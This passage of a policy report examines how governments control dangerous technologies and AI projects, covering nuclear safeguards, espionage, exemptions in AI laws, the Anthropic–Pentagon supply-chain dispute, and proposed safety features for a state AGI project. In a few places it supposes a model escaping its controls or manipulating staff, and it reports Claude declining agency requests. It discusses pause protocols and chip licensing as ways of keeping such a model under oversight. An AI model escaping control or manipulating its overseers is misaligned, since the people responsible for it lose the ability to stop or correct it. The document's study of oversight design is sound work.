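The AUKUS governments have the better legal argument, since the clause is in the standard agreement and plainly covers military uses other than explosives. Their case on precedent is weaker. In *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, they promise the "highest non-proliferation standard" but reject a single model for all countries. Some flexibility is reasonable because designs differ. But a future government that wants weaker checks can make the same argument, and confidential terms would be hard to use as a standard.

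South Korea told the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to begin talks on submarine safeguards, and the two held their first technical meeting on 8 October. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China objected at the Board's November meeting and that the United States defended the IAEA's right to negotiate.

South Korea's plan carries different risks from Australia's. South Korea would import uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, which is much harder to turn into a bomb than weapons-grade fuel. But it would make the fuel at home, so inspectors would have to follow loose material through a factory. If safeguards stopped when the uranium entered the factory, inspectors would lose track of far more than if safeguards continued until the fuel entered the submarine.

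South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. Every year since 2007, the IAEA has concluded that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. A South Korean official told reporters that Washington would not trust the country with fuel if the talks went badly, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. The United States, as the supplier, may therefore have more influence over the terms than the IAEA's inspectors do.

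No country has yet concluded an Article 14 arrangement. Talks with Australia were still under way in June 2026, after another round in Australia in March, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). Inspectors had also visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work.

| Power | A company exporting satellites | An American government arms sale | Submarine fuel for Australia |
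|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The department that issues the licence | The President, or Congress by passing a law | The supplier governments or Australia; the IAEA can delay agreement on procedures |
| Inspect | Government monitors and investigators | Government auditors and the departments' own staff | The IAEA, within the terms of the arrangement |
| Publish | The State Department publishes charges and settlements | Congress and the public receive notice of large sales | The IAEA, without military secrets |
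| Punish | Fines, loss of export rights or prosecution | Prosecution of individuals for crimes | The IAEA's Board can report a breach to the UN Security Council |

### Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos

These controls all concern transfers that someone has requested or announced. The most damaging loss of American nuclear secrets came through a spy, Klaus Fuchs, and involved no company or export. Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled from the Nazis to Britain. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing information to Soviet intelligence.

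Fuchs went to the United States in late 1943 with a group of British scientists, and to Los Alamos the following August. He worked there on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it can sustain a chain reaction. British security officials had cleared him, and the Manhattan Project accepted their assurance without investigating him itself. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first atomic test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

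The Army opened the mail at Los Alamos and kept the town off the map, but these measures were poor protection against a scientist like Fuchs, whose job required him to know how the bomb worked. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on secrets from the laboratory.

American codebreakers found evidence of Fuchs's spying in decrypted Soviet messages in 1949, when he was a senior scientist at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the design he had described. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, though its engineers still had to build reactors and find enough uranium.

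### The Rudman report

In 1999, the Cox committee's claims about stolen warhead designs led Clinton to ask his intelligence advisers to examine security at the weapons laboratories. Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, chaired the panel. Its June report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, praised the laboratories' research but called the Energy Department "a dysfunctional bureaucracy that has proven it is incapable of reforming itself".

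The panel drew on two decades of reviews that had warned of the same weaknesses. Responsibility for security was scattered across the department, and the laboratories often resisted instructions from Washington. Officials once took nearly four years to repair a doorknob that had stuck open and allowed access to classified information. The department had the authority to correct all of these problems, but no competitor or regulator made it do so.

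Rudman's panel was also sceptical of the alarm in Congress, and complained that people had treated possible damage as "probable disaster". American intelligence agencies agreed in April 1999 that China had obtained secret information about American warheads, but could not establish how much came from spying at the laboratories. The government's main suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. He then pleaded guilty to one of 59 charges, mishandling classified data, and the judge apologised for his treatment.

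The panel recommended a separate weapons agency, either outside the department or largely self-governing within it. Congress chose the second option and created the NNSA that autumn. Congress also let the department fine its contractors for security breaches. In October 2006 police found classified documents from Los Alamos during a drug raid on a former contract worker's home. The next year the department proposed fining the University of California, which had run the laboratory until June 2006, $3 million.

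When the state owns a technology, officials decide who may receive it. They can share a reactor with an ally or refuse to share it with anyone, and they don't have to trust a company that profits from the sale. Keeping secrets depends on more ordinary work, such as checking people's backgrounds, limiting what each person can see and noticing when documents disappear. Security clearances and severe criminal penalties help a government do this, but it may also keep its most valuable secrets in one laboratory, where a single trusted employee can give away a great deal.

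## AI laws and their exemptions for governments

Governments license reactors and rocket launches, but neither the United States nor the European Union requires a company to get a licence before training an AI model. At the end of 2026, the laws that bind frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models) come mainly from the EU and a few American states. These laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and some protect employees who raise concerns.

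The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security work. California's law does not mention governments that train their own models, but it does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. The American federal government has no comparable law for frontier developers and relies on voluntary agreements with them. Its armed forces write their own rules on AI.

A company can also try to restrict the state through its terms of sale. Anthropic tried this in 2026, and the Defense Department responded by excluding Anthropic's products from defence contracts.

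### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates public authorities as well as companies, so a health ministry that released its own diagnostic system would have to follow it. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information from these companies, test their models and fine them.

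Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exemption applies regardless of who runs the system, so it covers contractors as well as armies. *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law already covers military operations.

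The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a company sells the same system to an army and a police force, the police version must comply with the Act. A military system also comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian work, even temporarily.

The exemption covers AI "systems" but does not mention the general-purpose models inside them, whose developers have separate duties. A state project could still avoid those duties, because they begin only when a developer puts a model on the market, and a defence ministry that trained a model for its own use might never release it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that research and development before release fall outside the Act.

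Negotiators settled the clause in the final stage of talks on the Act. Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, argues that it departs from earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), for example, the court held that a government that made telephone and internet companies keep customers' data could not escape EU law merely by citing national security. National security is also hard to separate from public security, which the Act covers. The same face recognition system might help an intelligence service look for a spy and the police look for a thief.

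The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. It mainly covers AI use by public authorities and by companies acting for them. But Article 3 excludes national defence altogether and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and no international body can fine a state or order it to stop using a system.

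### State laws that omit the state

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes its main requirements as transparency, critical safety incident reports and whistleblower protection. The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to the official summary on CalMatters. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models* notes. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million.

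SB 53 has no general exemption for government developers. A federal laboratory would probably not count as a large developer anyway, because it does not earn revenue as a company does. California also could not enforce the law against a federal laboratory unless Congress clearly allowed it, for the same reason that Kentucky could not require federal plants to obtain air permits.

The federal government appears in two of the law's provisions. The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. The second provision resembles section 110 of the *Atomic Energy Act*, because the parties to a contract can release the developer from a public duty. They do not have to tell anyone they have done so, whereas the President had to report the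 Groom Lake exemption to Congress.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required a developer to be an individual, a company or some other "nongovernmental organization", which excluded government developers. New York then rewrote the Act to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns frontier developers, and the constitutional limit on regulating federal agencies applies there as well.

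### Voluntary reviews in Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service, decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to qualify. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

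Trump had planned a 21 May ceremony to sign a version with a 90-day review. He cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks told him the delay would help China, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026).

The NSA is a sensible choice to judge whether a model could break into computers, because few organisations know more about the subject. But it belongs to a department that wants to use the models. Its tests are classified, so outsiders cannot compare how it judges companies' models with how it judges military ones.

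In late September technology executives agreed to a White House accord on AI. According to the Hindustan Times, they promised to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to stop their tools from hacking into other systems unintentionally. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it. Such an audit would also be little help in judging a government project whose designers intended something dangerous.

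On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Two of these four leaders come from organisations that use AI for intelligence or war. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and the announcement gave it no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a training run.

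The Justice Department followed by announcing its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six tasks, including recommending enforcement priorities and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Federal prosecutors should, at the task force's request, notify it before they seek charges in a case involving AI. This could prevent contradictory prosecutions. It also gives senior officials an early chance to discourage a case that would embarrass the government.

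Under binding export controls, companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to send the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and can face fines or prosecution if they ship them without one. In January 2025 the department issued a rule to control the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Agencies sending items abroad for official use can rely on the same government exceptions that cover satellites and radar.

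### Rules that armies write for themselves

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The directive is binding inside the department, but the department wrote it, enforces it and can replace it.

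On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The instruction is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach to using AI in warfare.

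The White House's national security memorandum on AI tells agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly and buy from several suppliers. It also requires testing, forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for obeying the law. But it replaced President Biden's 2024 version, along with guidance that had listed prohibited uses of AI. The privacy group EPIC accuses it of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Citizens cannot sue under the memorandum, because it creates no legal rights against the government.

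An October report by GAO showed how the Pentagon follows its own advice. Its auditors surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. A 2021 memo had set out six principles for responsible AI, including continuous monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

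- Most of the projects had taken at least first steps to follow the principles.
- Four officials said their project's requirements did not match them.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once troops were using it.
- The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

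Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The empty posts are more worrying because the office serves every project. GAO recommended that the department deal with the staff shortage and clarify who oversees AI. The auditors can inspect projects and publish their findings, as they did at the nuclear weapons plants, but they cannot stop a project.

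The department is reorganising to build autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the President can create the command alone, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. A Senate defence bill contains a similar plan. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had issued new guidance with deadlines for the work.

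Much less is public about China's rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a model that only the armed forces use. In a 2021 position paper, China told other governments that people should keep control of weapons and that countries should be cautious about military AI. But the Chinese military is not known to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09, and foreign analysts cannot tell who inside it has the authority to reject a new system.

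| Rule | Whom it binds | Treatment of state or military work | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies and public authorities | Explicit exemption for exclusively military, defence and national security systems | The Commission and national authorities |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Excludes defence; national security is optional | Each state's own oversight bodies, and a conference of member states |
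| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | No general exemption, but gives way to conflicting federal contracts | California's Attorney General |
| June executive order | Federal agencies; voluntary for developers | No separate rules for models the government trains | The White House |
| September accord | Nobody, legally | None | Auditors, by agreement with the companies |
| Chip export controls | Exporters | Exceptions for official use | The Commerce Department |
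| NSPM-11 and Directive 3000.09 | Military and intelligence staff | Written for such work | The agencies themselves and the White House |

### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supplied a version called ClaudeGov for government work. In January 2026 the Defense Department asked for "unrestricted use" for "all lawful purposes". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Anthropic refused to allow use for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons.

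A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and did not intend to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore largely about who should decide on such uses.

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as sabotage. He also banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military.

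The government argued that an army cannot rely on a tool whose maker may object during an operation. It had evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but argued that a company that sells an essential system should not keep control over its lawful uses. This is a serious argument because voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president.

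Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, and pointed out that the department called Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the company's evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The department could have avoided Anthropic's restrictions by buying from another supplier. It was harder to use the need for reliable weapons to justify banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

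The designation rested on two statutes, so two courts reviewed it. The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. On 27 August, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had misused this statute and had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. She wrote of the government's evidence in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), "The record is slim." Her permanent injunction blocks the wider measures.

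The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought this statute required malice too.

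The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after delivery. The majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The same article notes that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the department had also skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but that the majority considered the error harmless.

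On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing.

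For now the Defense Department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, while other agencies may use them. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The dispute shows that a supplier's terms give it only a weak power to stop the state. A company can refuse a sale or train a model to decline certain tasks, and it can explain its reasons in public. But it has no right to inspect a classified operation, and the worst penalty it can impose is to end the contract. The department can then turn to a competitor that sets fewer restrictions.

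National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concludes that the government may treat a supplier's restrictions on use as a supply chain risk in themselves. NSPM-11 goes further and requires contracts or other means to prevent any company from blocking, weakening or secretly altering an AI system on which the military depends. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

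This protects soldiers from losing a tool in battle, but it also removes an outside check on the government when the Pentagon is due to rewrite its own rule on autonomous weapons. A department with no plans to build a certain weapon can later decide to build it, and a contract term would have required it to negotiate first.

### A developer becomes a contractor overnight

Suppose a California company trains frontier models and earns $2 billion a year selling access to them. On 1 January 2027 it keeps the same staff, computers and models, but signs a contract with the Defense Department, moves its advanced work onto a classified network and stops releasing new models.

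| Duty | Position under the contract | Legal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Uncertain | SB 53 still applies to the company, but not where it strictly conflicts with the contract |
| Report incidents to California | Lost for classified incidents | Federal secrecy law overrides state law, and SB 53 gives way to the contract |
| Outside audits | Uncertain | The September accord is voluntary; the contract decides who may test the models |
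| Protect whistleblowers | Kept, with fewer people they may tell | Federal law protects contractors' employees, but not leaks of classified information |
| Obey export controls | Kept | The company is still an exporter, though it may act under a government exception |
| Pay for harm | Uncertain | The government contractor defence, secrecy and indemnities can each defeat or shift a claim |

Whether the company must publish a safety plan depends on how the Defense Department drafts the contract. SB 53 lets developers redact details to protect national security, so the company could publish a general plan without revealing secrets. If the contract forbids it to publish anything about its safety methods, the duty to publish a plan no longer applies. California could argue that a partial plan was possible and that there was no strict conflict, but the state's lawyers might not have the clearances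 to read the contract.

Incident reports are less likely to reach California. If a model escaped its controls on the classified network, the company would tell the department, whose officials might have caused the problem by asking for looser controls. California's emergency office would hear about it only if the department agreed. The company would still have to report incidents involving its older public models to California.

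SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so the company loses no legal protection in that respect. Government testers would probably examine the models more thoroughly than a private auditor could, since NSPM-11 requires testing and the department has secret information about threats. They would also work for the customer. GAO can examine the records of many defence contracts, but it usually does so long after the important decisions are made.

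California protects safety staff who tell the state's Attorney General or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger. The law added a chapter to the state's Labor Code, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. A federal statute, 10 USC 4701, protects employees of defence contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or GAO about a substantial danger to public health or safety. Different rules apply to work for intelligence agencies. Whichever rules apply, an engineer who gives classified details to a reporter or a California official can lose their clearance and face prosecution, even if the danger is real.

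A company's export obligations may become stricter. A model designed for a weapon can fall under the State Department's rules, and showing controlled technical information to a foreign employee in California can count as an export. A company with many foreign researchers might have to move some of them off the project. The government, however, can instruct the company to send the same information to an ally.

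The company's liability depends most on what the government asked for. The *Boyle* defence could protect the company if a feature that officials specified hurts someone. But the defence fits a frontier model badly, because developers train the model's behaviour and cannot specify all of it in advance. A court might therefore find that the government never approved the behaviour that caused the harm. The victim would still have to prove what happened, and the government could withhold the evidence as a state secret.

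Under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, the department can also indemnify defence contractors against unusually hazardous risks. An indemnified company would have less financial reason to be careful, as was true of nuclear contractors before 1988.

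## Proposals for a government-run AI project

Shareholders still own the company in that example, and the Defense Department is only its customer. Some politicians and writers want the government to direct or own the work itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Congress has not created the programme.

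At the end of 2026, the United States has no publicly known state project to build AGI. It has a government science programme, the Genesis Mission, and there are several proposals for the state to own some or all of the leading AI companies.

### Five forms of state control

| Form | Who owns the models | Who decides what to train | What exists in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central laboratory | The government | The government | Proposals |
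| Contractors under state direction | The companies or the government, depending on the contract | The government | Proposals; the Pentagon buys AI but is not known to direct the training of frontier models |
| Allied public-private partnership | Companies and several governments | A joint body | Proposals |
| Public shareholding | The company, with the state as part-owner | The company's board, where the state may have seats | A stake in the chipmaker Intel, and reported talks with AI developers |
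| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | Proposals |

The commission's plan was closest to contracting, because under it the government would sign long contracts with AI and data centre companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded smaller contracts, worth up to $200 million each, to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. Those contracts bought AI for military use and left the companies in charge of their own research. Hatz mentions plans for an allied project modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that a group of mostly European governments funds together.

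The project's form affects which outside rules still apply to it. Laws such as California's SB 53 would still bind a company that the federal government partly owned, but they would bind a contractor less and probably wouldn't bind a federal laboratory at all.

### What the Genesis Mission does

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The White House compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it mostly pays for scientists to use AI. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page updated in 2026, describes a single system that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI.

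The US Department of Energy chose the first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, the department's own laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. One team is building a computer simulation of a fusion device, and another is looking for molecules that can extract rare-earth metals. The teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, owned its plants and kept its results secret.

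FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that by late November 2026 about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to their models and other help. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, said a lack of money was limiting it. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the programme, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

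Congress has the most outside control over Genesis because it controls the budget. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, but Congress had not passed a final budget when Gil spoke. Congress can limit the programme's size this way, but budget decisions are poorly suited to judging whether a particular model is safe. If Genesis trained its own frontier model, the model would belong to the department, which already regulates itself at the weapons plants.

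### Proposals to own the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would require the largest AI developers to give half of their stock to a national fund. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reports that the government would hold voting shares and have equal representation on each company's board. The fund would first pay dividends to all Americans and later support healthcare, education and housing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026). Sanders argues that the public has a claim on the profits because companies trained their models on public information.

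With half the board seats, the government's directors could probably block a dangerous release. But a long pause would reduce the dividend, giving voters and the government a financial reason to oppose it.

Trump has shown interest in a milder version. Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?* that Trump's officials held early talks about companies voluntarily giving up shares, and that Trump told reporters the result could be "a partnership with the American public". OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5 per cent stake, according to Kalash (2026) in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*. Kalash supports small public stakes but warns that a government could become the companies' shareholder, customer and regulator at once, and suggests a separate fund with limited voting rights as a safeguard.

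Others want the state to run the companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose a takeover only if investors abandon the two firms. Research would move to public laboratories under Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He points out that people outside the laboratories cannot tell whether the companies' warnings of catastrophe are sincere or meant to impress investors. He also criticizes a draft bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

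Ackerman had described a legal route a year earlier in his newsletter, Forever Wars. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put government orders ahead of private ones and direct scarce supplies. But the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, and Congress let the power to requisition property lapse the following year. Ackerman therefore suggests using a future bailout to impose contract terms just short of confiscation. He hopes that judges will defer to claims of national security, and would consider adding justices to the Supreme Court if they don't. Relying on deferential courts is the weakest part of his case, because the resulting project would need courts willing to restrain it. The public could also know less about a classified government laboratory than about the companies he distrusts.

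In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns AI companies, and "soft" versions such as state shareholdings or profit-sharing. He argues that competition between firms reveals which ideas work, whereas officials who owned AI would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He also fears that government control would threaten free speech, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation to nationalisation.

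His argument about innovation will not persuade people who want AI to develop more slowly. But his preference for general regulation has a practical advantage, because a regulator can usually fine or stop a company more easily than it can another part of the government.

### Would state control be safer?

One argument for a state project is security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies may be unable to keep foreign states from stealing their models without government help. But the government can help guard a private laboratory without owning it. Secrecy may also delay rivals less than its supporters hope. Hatz describes a 2022 study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even under that level of security.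 Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research.

A single project could also end the race between American companies. Its leaders could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful competitor would overtake them. Schneier and Sanders add that it would save the money and energy companies now spend on training similar models.

However, a government-run project might worsen the race between countries. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see an American AGI project the same way. A project's leaders might also misjudge their rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution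 on false estimates of German and Soviet progress.

Supporters also expect more public accountability. Schneier and Sanders think Congress would supervise the laboratories more rigorously than investors do, and want the models to be open and transparent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But accountability conflicts with security, because publishing the models would also give them to foreign rivals, and classifying the laboratory's work would leave voters little to judge.

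The most serious objection is that state control would concentrate power. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned in Fortune (2026) that a government that owned AI could use it to rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Private ownership also concentrates power, but a government can investigate a company, and rivals can hire its unhappy staff. A national monopoly would have no domestic rivals, and any officials who investigated it would work for the government that owned it.

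### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to reduce the danger if the government centralises AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. She bases her answers on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not say how many people she interviewed or which of them supported each idea, so the list is informed opinion rather than a measured consensus. She also sets out no remedy for leaders who refuse to comply, so the outcomes in the last column below are inferred from the powers she proposes.

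| Feature | What it requires | Who would enforce it | If the project's leaders refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangers at set times, after large increases in computing and when listed abilities appear | Project leaders, internal auditors and a Board | Staff can use a dissent channel or become whistleblowers |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can start a short halt | A designated staff member stops the run; the Board decides whether it resumes | The Board has no separate switch |
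| Board oversight | Approval before larger training runs and new internal uses | The Board, under an act of Congress | Congress or a court would have to act |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices, another estimates the chance of catastrophe | The two teams, perhaps with a special inspector general | An inspector general could tell Congress |
| Geopolitics division | Officials track rivals and plan for crises, including theft of a model or a coup by insiders | A separate office, perhaps in the Defense Department | It can warn the President but not give orders |
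| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check an international agreement on AI | An Energy Department laboratory outside the core project | Its work can continue, but nobody has to use it |
| Automated research plan | Limits on how far AI may speed up AI research | Safety teams write the plan and the Board approves it | The same as for Board oversight |

The pause rules are the most detailed. For example, a worker who saw a model trying to escape its controls could have a designated colleague stop the training run at once. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The worker might have to justify the halt to the auditors and the risk team within an hour, and if the threat seemed credible, the Board would hear within several more hours. Letting everyone stop the work creates a risk of sabotage, which Hastings-Woodhouse would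 limit by requiring senior approval for longer pauses.

The Board would consist of civilian technical experts. Staff would have to present a safety case before a training run, after its first stage, before internal use and before the model gained new permissions. A supermajority of the Board would have to agree before work continued. The proposal would leave decisions about the strategic use of AI to others, but admits that no clear line separates strategy from safety.

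Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a fixed limit on how much AI can speed up the research. If AI made the research 30 times faster, human reviewers might need at least 30 times as many hours to keep up, a problem that did not arise with reactors.

### If the leaders refuse

Leaders who started a training run without the Board's consent would break the law that created it. But Hastings-Woodhouse proposes no penalty and does not say who could sue. A court might never see the evidence if the government called it a state secret, as it did over Groom Lake. Congress could cut off funding, but the run might finish before legislators voted.

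The project would also control the means of halting its own work. Its data centres would have no outside connection, so even the President would have to order a halt through the designated staff member. Leaders determined to continue could replace that person.

Hastings-Woodhouse's own chapter on treaties contains a possible solution. She describes "offline licensing", in which AI chips work only with a valid licence, as a way to enforce export controls and perhaps international agreements. If the Board issued the licences, it could stop the computers by refusing one, and leaders would have to bypass the chips' licensing mechanism rather than simply ignore a written refusal. The RAND researchers she cites expect this kind of technology to take several years to develop.

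Conflict with the Board seems likely. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be needed. Leaders who believed China was about to overtake them would have a strong reason to bypass the Board. A president who agreed with them could nominate more willing members or leave seats empty.

### Four designs for oversight

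Hastings-Woodhouse draws on several existing institutions without setting them out as alternatives. Adapted to an AI project, the main forms of outside and internal oversight could work as follows:

| | Civilian licensor | External adviser | Independent internal regulator | Cleared legislators with inspectors general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
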